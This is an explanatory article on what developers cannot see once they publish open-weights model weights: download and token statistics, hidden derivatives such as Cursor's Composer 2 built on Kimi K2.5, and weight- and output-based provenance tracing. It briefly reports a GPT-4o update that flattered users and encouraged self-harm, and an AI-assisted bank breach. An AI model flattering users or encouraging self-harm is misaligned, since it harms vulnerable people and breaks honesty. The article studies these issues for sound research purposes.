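# The visibility gap for open-weights models after release

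## What a developer stops seeing when it publishes weights

An open-weights model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all published language models this way, commonly through the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Developers can instead keep the parameters private and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API) that other software can call. Open release gives many more people a copy of the model and lets outsiders examine its internals and test it, but it leaves the developer without a record of what those people do. The visibility gap is the difference between what people do with a released model and what its developer can observe.

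The gap matters more because a developer doesn't know everything its model can do on release day. Users keep finding prompts, tools and training recipes that get more out of the same parameters. A capability discovery occurs when someone finds that a released model can do something its developer had not reported, and it may happen on a machine the developer doesn't know about. Anyone who has to judge what such a model can do, for a safety decision or a purchase, therefore works from partial evidence.

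### Weights, derivatives and scaffolds

A language model turns input text into output text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts them on large amounts of text to improve the output, and they hold whatever the model has learned. OpenAI says the larger of its two gpt-oss-safeguard models has 117 billion parameters, which fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most open-weights releases are not "open source" in the usual software sense, because the developers keep the training data and code to themselves. The weights and some freely available software are enough to run or change the model.

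A derivative is a model that someone makes from a released one by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), merging it with another model, compressing it or editing its weights. For example, OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning its gpt-oss models to sort content according to a policy that the user writes. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or several attempts, such as a program that runs the model's code, returns the error message and prompts the model for a corrected version. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools, sampling or further training to bring out what a model can do. A simple example is letting a model try a puzzle ten times and keeping the attempt that works.

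That last example can move a score a long way. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's rules for developing and releasing its most powerful models, testers grade simple hacking challenges by "pass@10", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten independent tries. Take a model that solves a given challenge on one try in five. Its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. So 20% and 89% are both accurate figures for the same weights on the same challenge, and a reader who sees only one of them will get a very different idea of the model. (The trick pays off only where the solver can recognise a right answer, as in a hacking puzzle that ends in a hidden string of text.)

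### Logs from a hosted model, none from a copy

Usage logs are records of prompts and outputs, kept by whoever runs a model for others. Bengio and colleagues place the options for sharing a model on a scale, from models that nobody outside the company can access to models released with all their data and code. For logs, the dividing point on that scale is whether others can download the model. If they can't, every request passes through a service the developer controls, even when customers can fine-tune the model through an API. For example, OpenAI tells users of its API that its abuse-monitoring logs may contain their prompts, the model's responses and metadata drawn from both. A developer with such logs can search them for a pattern, investigate a surprising answer, block an account, or write a new test for something it had not thought to check.

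Downloaded copies of a model send no data back to its developer. OpenAI states on its gpt-oss help page that it does not receive or process the data people send to copies they host themselves, unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners. OpenAI also does not offer the gpt-oss models in ChatGPT or its own API, so it lacks even a sample of ordinary traffic to learn from.

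The developer also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Thinking Machines, another developer, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its account of its own release policy, that "release is irreversible". A discovery about the model's capabilities two years after release therefore applies to every copy people still have, even if the developer has removed the model from its website.

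Many developers that publish weights also host their models, so they can still see some of their users. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines put the full weights of its model Inkling on Hugging Face and at the same time opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker, its own customization platform. The users a developer sees this way are probably unrepresentative. Bengio and colleagues note that one reason people run a model on their own devices is to keep control of sensitive data, and those people have little reason to use the developer's platform.

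Logs also record what users try, which differs from what a model can do. If no customer connects the model to the right tool, the logs don't show what it would have done with that tool. A request may fail because of a clumsy prompt, and successes may be hard to spot because a log holds the model's answer but often doesn't show whether it was right.

Hosted services do not keep records of all use. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it retains neither their prompts nor the responses once it has processed a request. It also says that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety checks for these customers look at each interaction separately. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese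 company that publishes open-weights models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that closed providers' view of what happens downstream "remains narrow". But a closed developer does not have to contend with derivatives that outsiders have made from its weights and run on their own machines.

### What a developer can still know

A developer directly sees the traffic on its own app, API or fine-tuning platform. This traffic is its most detailed evidence of use, but the developer has almost none for a model it does not serve, such as gpt-oss.

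Other use leaves public traces in forum posts, derivatives on Hugging Face, research papers, and entries on leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score). OpenAI's help page directs gpt-oss users to the Hugging Face model pages for questions and tips, to GitHub for reproducible bugs in OpenAI's reference code, and to a form for reporting content that breaks OpenAI's policies. These traces exist only because someone chose to write or upload them, so they lean towards what people find worth showing to others.

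The rest is private use, which the developer does not see at all. A law firm runs the model over its own documents, a hobbyist works offline, or a start-up fine-tunes a derivative and never uploads it. Most use through hosts, companies other than the developer that run open-weights models and sell access to them, also belongs here. Logs of that use may exist, but the host holds them, and unless it shares them, the developer is as unaware of a discovery they contain as of one that nobody recorded. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, explains why such records are seldom shared. Developers do not learn how customers use their model unless the company deploying it monitors that use and passes the information on. Activity logs may contain personal data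 that nobody may lawfully share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also block sharing.

Models and techniques move between these layers, mostly from private use into public traces. A company may use its own fine-tuned version for a year before publishing it, or a graduate student may write up a trick that colleagues have known for months. The date on a public trace is therefore the latest possible date of the discovery, which may have happened much earlier. A few months without new findings on the forums are weak evidence that nobody has found anything.

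Publishing weights can also help a developer learn about its model. Bengio and colleagues argue that because anyone can examine open weights, more people study the model, evaluate it and test it for vulnerabilities, which makes it more likely that someone will identify its flaws and good uses. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. The developer loses a detailed record of ordinary use and gains a sparse, scattered one that includes some very expert work. A careful paper by outsiders can be more useful for judging capability than a great many routine chats.

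### One model, three numbers

People who disagree about what a released model can do are often talking about different quantities. For example, a hypothetical model, Heron, might be tested on 100 software bugs, with an automatic check of whether it repaired each one.

| Quantity | What it means | Heron | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-released score | the result the developer published for the unmodified model | 41% | the developer's own report |
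| Best shown result | the highest reproduced result that anyone has made public with the same weights or a derivative | 58% | public traces, after checking |
| Attainable capability | what a competent team could get from the weights with a stated budget by a stated date | 66%, with $50,000 by the end of next year | an estimate |

Heron's developer tested it with a plain prompt and one attempt per bug, and it scored 41%. Eight months later, a university group fine-tuned Heron on 3,000 worked repairs and added a scaffold that runs the program's tests and lets the model try again. The group reported 58% and uploaded the derivative, and a second group downloaded it and got the same score. A forum user claimed 71% but posted no code, so the best demonstrated result remained 58%. A company had reached 63% on its own servers but told nobody. Estimates of attainable capability are meant to allow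 for unpublished results like this one.

The gap between 41 and 58 is not unusual. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a small number of examples, together with longer iterative reasoning, raised a model's performance significantly above its advertised capabilities. They call this unused capability a "capability overhang" and say that researchers do not understand it well for open-weights models. A developer can narrow the gap by trying harder to elicit capabilities before release, as Meta says it does when it trains a model further in risky domains to find its upper bound, but the results it publishes still reflect the methods available at the time.

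The as-released score is usually the lowest of the three, but the best shown result may be lower if outsiders cannot reproduce the developer's 41%. A derivative trained on the test's answers shows that the test has leaked, and its score should not appear in any of the rows.

Attainable capability has to be stated with a budget and a date. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that an assessor of open weights has to track the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, meaning what a well-resourced outsider could extract. An upper limit with no budget is hard to test, whereas a claim of 66% for $50,000 by a given day can be proved wrong. The budget matters because users differ in what they can do. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams who can retrain a model fully; and actors with resources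 comparable to the developer's. Heron's attainable capability would differ for each group until somebody publishes their work. Once the university group has uploaded its derivative and scaffold, anyone able to run them can reach 58%, even if they could not have done so alone. Tse and colleagues make this point about unsafe derivatives, which a capable team can build and an ordinary user can then download.

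### Who has stated the problem

Tse and colleagues state the problem most directly, putting the developer's loss of visibility first in their list of misuse risks. After release, the developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse, trace a particular misuse to its source or know when someone has removed the safeguards. They suggest substitutes, including abuse patterns on comparable closed services, monitoring of derivatives on public sites, and early-warning arrangements shared by many organisations. These can reveal kinds of misuse but "do not close the visibility gap". Their concern is misuse, but the same reasoning applies to capability in general, since the developer also cannot see when a chemist, for example, gets unexpectedly good answers.

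Casper and colleagues, including people at Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute, write that nobody can centrally monitor open-weights models the way a company monitors its API. Researchers also struggle to track where the models spread and what effects they have, which makes it hard to weigh harms against benefits. The team read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weights model families from 2025 and found no mention of any technique for tracing the models after release. They warn that developers may have used such techniques without reporting them.

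Bengio and colleagues agree that open-weights models are harder to monitor, and they see fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international group of researchers calls for tools to trace the origin of harmful models in circulation, arguing that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

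The second version of Meta's framework, from April 2026, lists "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring of models" as one of three areas for continuing research. Tse and colleagues cite it as a sign that developers themselves acknowledge the weakness of monitoring for open weights. That reads slightly too much into the passage, since the framework also covers closed products and the sentence does not single out open releases. The passage is better evidence that monitoring after release is immature everywhere.

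These groups base their case mainly on how downloading works, and they hardly differ on that. The size of the gap is an empirical question that depends on how many people download the weights and how many use the developer's own service instead.

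## How much use happens out of sight

Nobody has counted how many people use a given open-weights model, or how often. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls measuring adoption "inherently hard" in a brief on China's open models. There are only a few partial counts, each from an organisation that sees one stage between the published file and the finished product. Developers can still learn a fair amount from these counts if they know what each one leaves out.

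### Downloads

The easiest usage figure to find is the download count on a model's Hugging Face page, which covers the past 30 days. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million monthly downloads for gpt-oss-120b, or about 100,000 a day. The model is very unlikely to be gaining 100,000 new users every day, since it needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Much of the traffic is probably automated. If a cloud service starts 500 new servers a day and each one downloads the weights as it boots, that service adds 15,000 downloads to the monthly count. A company that downloads the weights once and serves the model to 10,000 employees from its own copy adds only one download.

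Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) tried to clean up these numbers in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Four of the nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team used the company's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day, so the service with 500 servers would count for about 30 downloads a month instead of 15,000 if its servers share an account. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

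Old models still looked too popular after this. For example, vLLM, a program for serving language models, has automated tests that repeatedly download a small model called OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses it. So for many of their results the team counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, arguing that a better or more efficient version usually appears within a year. This is a sensible way to measure popularity, but it is less useful to a model developer. A company that has spent 18 months building a product on the same weights drops out of the filtered count, although its engineers may know more about the model than anyone else outside the developer.

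In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of these downloads and American developers' models for 15.8%, the first time China had led. Companies' share of all downloads was about 69% up to 2022 but had fallen to 37% in 2025, while the shares of individual users and online communities grew.

Three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) together accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. They convert models to run faster or on smaller machines, often by quantisation (storing each weight with fewer digits). A developer that checks only its own page misses everyone who gets the model this way.

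Longpre and colleagues can credit a derivative's downloads to the original model only if they know which model it was derived from, and Hugging Face's labels often omit this. They therefore paid trained annotators to record it for the 2,875 most downloaded models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads. In this group, models made by supervised fine-tuning took 21% of downloads, models made by continued pretraining (further training on a large body of raw text or code) took 16%, and quantised models took 4%, for a total of 41%. About 7% of downloads went to models that had been adapted two or more times.

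The 41% doesn't necessarily hold for a particular language model, because the sample goes back to 2020 and includes many image classifiers and search tools. Habits have also changed since then. Quantised models made up 1.1% of downloads in the same group in 2023 and 12.2% in 2025.

The dataset also covers only models that were public when the team collected it. It leaves out fine-tunes that companies keep in private Hugging Face repositories and those their makers had deleted. Longpre and colleagues call download figures "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for trends and relative popularity. If gpt-oss-120b's downloads tripled in a month, OpenAI would have good reason to look for a cause, but it couldn't tell from 3 million downloads a month whether the model has 20,000 regular users or 2 million.

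### Hosted traffic

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a better measure of use than file transfers. Hosts count them for billing, and so do routers, services that pass a customer's request to a host that runs the chosen model. Some routers publish their totals.

Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs AI Gateway, which carries tens of trillions of tokens a month. Vercel's *Open weight models for teams routing production traffic off frontier APIs* gives three figures for the summer of 2026. Open-weights models handled 36% of the gateway's tokens in July, up from 11% in April. They accounted for 8.6% of spending, because they cost about a seventh as much per token as the leading closed models. Roughly one in eight enterprise teams on the gateway ran an open-weights model in production. A commentator could quote any of these as the open-weights share of business use, so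 it's worth checking whether a quoted share is of tokens, spending or customers.

Some reports give larger numbers for OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the analyst firm RedMonk, repeats a claim that Chinese open-weights models went from 4.5% of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. RedMonk credits the figure only to an unnamed "one report". *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, from the investment firm Wing, gives a share of about 61% by May 2026, but of all tokens on OpenRouter, not just enterprise tokens. The two figures are roughly consistent and probably describe OpenRouter accurately, but they are much weaker evidence about the market as a whole.

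Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a data source but decided against it because they found its range of models and its user base limited, and its figures skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere. This skew can be large. Suppose developers send 800 billion tokens a day to closed models and 200 billion to open ones, a true open share of 20%. Most users of closed models go straight to the company that makes them, so only a tenth of that traffic passes through OpenRouter, compared with half of the open traffic. OpenRouter would then carry 80 billion closed tokens and 100 billion open ones, and its figures would show an open share of 56%.

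OpenRouter's late 2025 study of about 100 trillion tokens covers what people use open-weights models for, but it includes only requests that came through OpenRouter.

The work that reaches these services is also not a representative sample. Vercel reports that teams send most of their tokens to cheap models and keep the leading closed models for calls where a mistake would be serious. Hosts' logs therefore mostly show open-weights models doing routine jobs and give little evidence of how they would handle hard ones. This may be changing. Vercel says that in July 2026, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first open-weights models to take a meaningful share of the work that only closed models used to do.

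### People's own machines

LM Studio is a program for running models on a personal computer. The account that supplies it with ready-made files, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of downloads in the most recent year Longpre and colleagues studied, more than any other publisher. DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. This is the best public sign of how much use takes place on people's own machines, but it only counts files downloaded. Someone who downloads a dozen models and deletes all but one after a brief try adds more to the count than someone who downloads one model and uses it offline every working day for a year.

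How much of a model's use happens this way must depend heavily on its size. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, small enough to run on almost any computer. gpt-oss-120b has nearly 300 times as many, so it needs a workstation or a server. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, very unlikely to run locally. Much of the use of a tiny model is therefore probably on private machines, while most use of a giant one is probably on the servers of hosts and large companies.

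### Asking the companies

A survey can reach companies that run models on their own servers, a kind of use that doesn't appear in router data. It counts the firms that say they use a model but usually doesn't measure how much they use it. Its accuracy also depends on whether the person who fills it in knows what the engineers have installed and what is inside the software the company buys.

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weights models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and reviewed written answers and internal evaluation records. They concluded that businesses across the American economy already use these models widely,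 and that much of the use is "hard to track". The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. They argue that someone can at least find a radio on a tower, whereas a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

Airbnb's deployment of Alibaba's Qwen models shows how little information about use reaches the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of the models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes as fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These roughly 330,000 daily uses, or about 10 million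 a month, could appear in the download statistics as only a handful of file transfers. Airbnb also told the investigators that it had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so Alibaba would have no sales record either.

DoorDash gave the same answer about payments. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs. Even this unusually full account leaves out cheaper trials, in which an engineer might notice something odd.

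Without the investigation, outsiders would have known much less. When the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb in April 2026, they cited its chief executive's remarks to Bloomberg, in which he called Qwen "fast and cheap". The report is limited as a measurement because it argues for a policy, uses three companies picked as illustrations, and takes its usage figures from the companies' own answers. It gives a good picture of three deployments but no basis for a national total.

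### Who can see what of gpt-oss-120b

Since OpenAI doesn't serve gpt-oss-120b itself, the evidence about its use is spread among other organisations.

| Who can see it | What they can see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the developer | the 30-day download count, public derivatives, comments on the model page, bug reports, published papers |
| Hugging Face | which users fetched the files and on which days, and all the derivatives it stores |
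| A router | tokens, speed and spending for each request that passes through it |
| A host | its own customers' prompts and the model's answers, unless it has promised not to keep them |
| A company that deploys the model | its own prompts, private fine-tunes and internal test scores, and often whether the answers were any good |
| Nobody | how many copies are running, what people did on machines that keep no log, and the best score that any private team has reached |

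Companies that deploy open-weights models have the best evidence about what the models can do, because they can check whether an answer worked. But each company knows only about its own work. Two firms may have found the same training trick a month apart without knowing it, and no outsider can combine their results.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

A strong result can be public while its connection to an open-weights model stays hidden. In March 2026, Cursor, the coding tool that Anysphere makes, launched a model called Composer 2 and described it as "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

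VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts on X as Fynn found the link within hours of the launch. He set up a proxy on his own computer, a program that displays the traffic between an application and the internet, and sent Cursor's traffic through it. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl", where "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. His post drew 2.6 million views. Cursor soon blocked this kind of interception, but by then one of its vice-presidents, Lee Robinson, had confirmed the connection. Its co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have disclosed the base model at the start. Fynn noted that Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked the same interception, so the link came out this quickly because of an oversight in Cursor's software.

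Moonshot's response suggests that it had known at least something about Cursor's use of its model. In a public post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot did not say when it had learned what Cursor was making, or whether it had seen any test results before the launch. Fireworks was better placed to know, because it ran the model for Cursor during the reinforcement learning.

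Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which the company finished after the leak, names the base model and explains the work. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing models on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It then continued the pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and earned rewards for good solutions. Robinson put the base model's contribution at roughly a quarter of the total computing, which means that Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pretraining only, so the ratio is uncertain.)

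Cursor tested both models with its own scaffold and also lists the scores Moonshot had published for two of the three tests. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Composer 2, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions) | none | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 50.8 | 47.3 | 61.7 |
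| SWE-bench Multilingual (bugs in public software projects) | 73.0 | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Cursor's apparent gain from further training Kimi K2.5 depends on the test and on which score is used as the baseline. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Cursor's own run of Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points but Moonshot's published score by only 0.7, and Cursor calls the two models' performance there similar. The same Kimi K2.5 weights scored 65.1 in Cursor's run and 73.0 in Moonshot's, a gap nearly as large as the apparent gain from the extra training. Part of the gap may come from Cursor's scaffold, which used a one-line prompt asking the model to solve the issue, with no instructions about writing or running tests.

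The 25-point gain on CursorBench is harder to interpret because Cursor keeps the test private, so outsiders can't repeat it, and trained Composer 2 in the same software environment the test uses. Some of the gain must come from familiarity with Cursor's tools. But the tasks look more like real work than those in the public tests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. The gain is therefore decent evidence that Composer 2 is better at the job Cursor wanted it for, but weak evidence that it is better at programming in general.

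Terminal-Bench gives the fairest comparison because it is a public test that anyone with access to Composer 2 can try to repeat. Composer 2 scored 61.7, which is 10.9 points above Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. If someone outside Cursor gets the same score, it becomes a candidate for Kimi K2.5's best shown result. The score was public before Fynn's post, but an outsider tracking Kimi K2.5 would have credited it to a rival.

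On 18 May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5. According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), Cursor built it from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and 85% of the total computing went into Cursor's own training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the new model's coding as rivaling that of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With so much new training, it is hard to tell how much of this ability came from Moonshot's weights. An estimate of the capability attainable from Kimi K2.5 could include Composer 2.5, but only for a budget several times the cost of training the original, which very few teams have.

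### Why hidden use is not a random sample

There are several reasons to think that the use a developer can't see differs from the use it can see, so studying the visible part and scaling up may not give an accurate picture of the whole.

Sensitive data tends to stay on private machines. Vercel gives legal requirements about where data may be stored as a main reason for self-hosting, and notes that open weights can run on a network with no outside connection. So work on patient records, unreleased source code and similar material is probably more common on private machines than on public hosts. Discoveries that depend on such material, such as a model's unexpected skill at reading a hospital's scanned notes, will tend to happen where nobody else can observe them.

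Cost also pushes the heaviest users toward self-hosting. Vercel estimates that renting graphics processors becomes cheaper than paying for a leading closed model at around two to five million tokens a day. But open-weights models are also available from cheap hosts, and self-hosting costs less than using them only above about 50 million tokens a day. A small team that wants to save money will therefore use a host, which at least keeps some records. The companies that self-host to save money have enormous workloads, the engineers to run them, and the resources to spend months improving a model on one task.

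Companies also have a reason to keep a good derivative to themselves, since a fine-tune that does a job better than anything on the market is worth money. Vercel mentions in passing that it runs a fine-tuned model in production. Cursor published Composer 2's scores to sell the product but didn't name the base model. VentureBeat argues that companies have an incentive to stay silent, especially when the base model is Chinese, although some licences require attribution. Public derivatives therefore come disproportionately from hobbyists, academics and companies whose business doesn't depend on the result.

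Criminals also don't publish how they use these models. The House committees describe a series of breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. In a case like this, the developer learns from the news, after the damage is done, what its model helped someone do.

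An estimate of what a model can do depends on the best attempts, and the teams with the most money and the most specialised data are the most likely to keep theirs private. The hidden work isn't necessarily better on average. Most of it is probably routine, like summarising phone calls. Failures are hidden too, because a company that spends $20,000 on a fine-tune that doesn't help has no reason to announce it.

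## Reading the public derivatives on Hugging Face

Some of the people who adapt an open-weights model upload the result, and anyone, including the model's developer, can download it and test it. Most of these derivatives come without a score that can be compared with the developer's own. Someone looking for a model's best shown result has to work through them in order:

1. List the derivatives whose uploaders name the model as a parent, including derivatives of derivatives.
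2. Look for derivatives whose uploaders don't name it.
3. Choose which ones to test.
4. Run the same evaluation on each of them and on the original model.
5. Record the highest score that holds up on a repeat, together with the exact set-up.

### Declared family trees

Uploaders on Hugging Face can describe a model in a document called a model card, whose metadata has a `base_model` field. Someone who uploads a model derived from Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, can enter Heron's name there and say whether the new model is a fine-tune, a quantised copy, a merge or an adapter (a small file of extra weights that users load alongside the original). As Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA*, the field is optional and Hugging Face doesn't verify it.

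In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these entries to draw family trees for the whole site. They downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models, then fetched the model cards one by one and found that about a third of the models had none. Many of the trees are broad and shallow, with a large number of models made directly from one base, but a few run to nearly 40 generations.

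One of their examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, whose tree has 147 models over five generations. The base model has 18 direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantised copies. The other 128 models all descend from two of the fine-tunes. Someone who looked only at models with Granite 3.1 listed as their parent would have found 18 of its 146 derivatives.

The search therefore has to continue down each branch, and deleted models can cut it short. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) that 1,612 of 33,870 parent models were no longer on the site. More than 3,000 models still named one of them, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, as their parent. It helps to search for the names of deleted models too.

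Laufer and colleagues also used metadata to study how models change from parent to child. They scored two models as similar if their metadata shared many terms, with rare terms counting for more. Two fine-tunes of the same parent were more like each other than like the parent, so the changes tend to run in the same direction. About 15% of children have a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms may forbid this. Children list fewer languages, and the lists shift towards English. A parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards labelled as automatically generated.

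This is evidence about how people label models, and only indirectly about the models. Some of the similarity between siblings probably comes from training software that fills in the same tags for everyone. A fine-tune tagged as English-only may still have most of its parent's ability in French. The shrinking model cards are a more practical problem, because the models furthest from the base have had the most work done on them but tend to have the least documentation of it.

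### Derivatives that nobody declared

The family trees include only declared relationships, and Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent. Usually the uploader left the field blank, but some people hide where a model came from. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

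The most direct check is to compare weights. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, but two models that start from different random numbers end up with unrelated weights, even if their design and training data are the same. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads a few hundred megabytes from fixed positions in a model's files and compares them with the same parts of 37 base models. A quantised copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merge from a list of candidate parents supplied by the user. For a merge whose author had published a mix of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37%, 35% and 29%.

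Someone who wants to hide a copy can reorder a model's internal units, which scrambles the weights but leaves its behaviour unchanged. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) gets round this by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of each block of the network, because the reordering cancels out in the product. The method then subtracts a pattern that all trained networks of this type share and compares what remains. The resulting score shows that two models have a common ancestor but not which came first. Upload dates usually settle the order. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships.

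Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, map a whole population of models by linking those whose weights are closest. To decide which model in a linked pair is the parent, they measure how many extreme values the weights contain, a number that tends to rise during general pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. Their method, MoTHer, got 83% to 100% of links right in collections they had built themselves from image models, but only 19% to 51% on three real families from Hugging Face.

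The 2025 atlas did much better on the same three families by adding rules based on how people use the site, such as assuming that quantised copies have no children, which was true of 99.41% of those with documented relationships. About one link in five was still wrong. These errors matter less for finding a best shown result, because a model linked to the wrong relative is still in the right family. The bigger worry is that the test relied mostly on relationships that uploaders had declared, and models with a hidden origin may be harder to place.

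Sometimes a model's descendants are public but the parent is not. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, studied models fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a low-rank change to each weight matrix. Each descendant is the parent plus its own low-rank change, so the parent can be recovered from what several descendants have in common. The paper presents this as a security weakness, because a developer may have kept the parent private on purpose. A developer that publishes several LoRA versions of an unreleased model may have in effect released the parent too, and should include the parent's abilities in its capability estimates.

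If a model is available only through an app or API, outsiders have to trace its origin from its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They do the same with unrelated models to see how much agreement to expect by chance. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of test to return a set of possible parents that contains all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. Ogawa (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, also works out which model descends from which without the weights, using the probabilities that each model assigns to given texts. This works because fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training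 texts, and models derived from it inherit the increase.

| Method | Result in tests | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | right parent for 13 of 13 models, no false matches in 107 wrong pairings | distillation, reordered weights, added layers |
| Block comparison (Thakur and Khoury) | perfect separation in tests on small models; 3 related and 7 unrelated Llama-2 lookalikes sorted correctly | distillation, a change in the network's shape |
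| Atlas (Horwitz and colleagues) | 79% to 85% of parent links right | distillation, merges with undeclared parents |
| Parent from LoRA descendants (Horwitz and colleagues) | near-exact recovery from five fine-tunes of an image classifier | full fine-tuning, descendants of different parents |
| Outputs only (Nikolić and colleagues) | 90% to 95% of flagged pairs were real, and 80% to 90% of real pairs were flagged | heavy further training, deliberate masking |

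Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model can gain much of the old one's ability without inheriting any of its weights, so weight comparison can't detect the link. The tests also covered few models, or models unlike the largest current ones. Bin Adil and Aamir say their perfect result should be read as "no errors at this scale", and Nikolić and colleagues tested no model above 4 billion parameters. Heavy further training is a particular concern because it also produces the strongest derivatives. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, had so much extra training that an output test might well have missed its link to Kimi K2.5.

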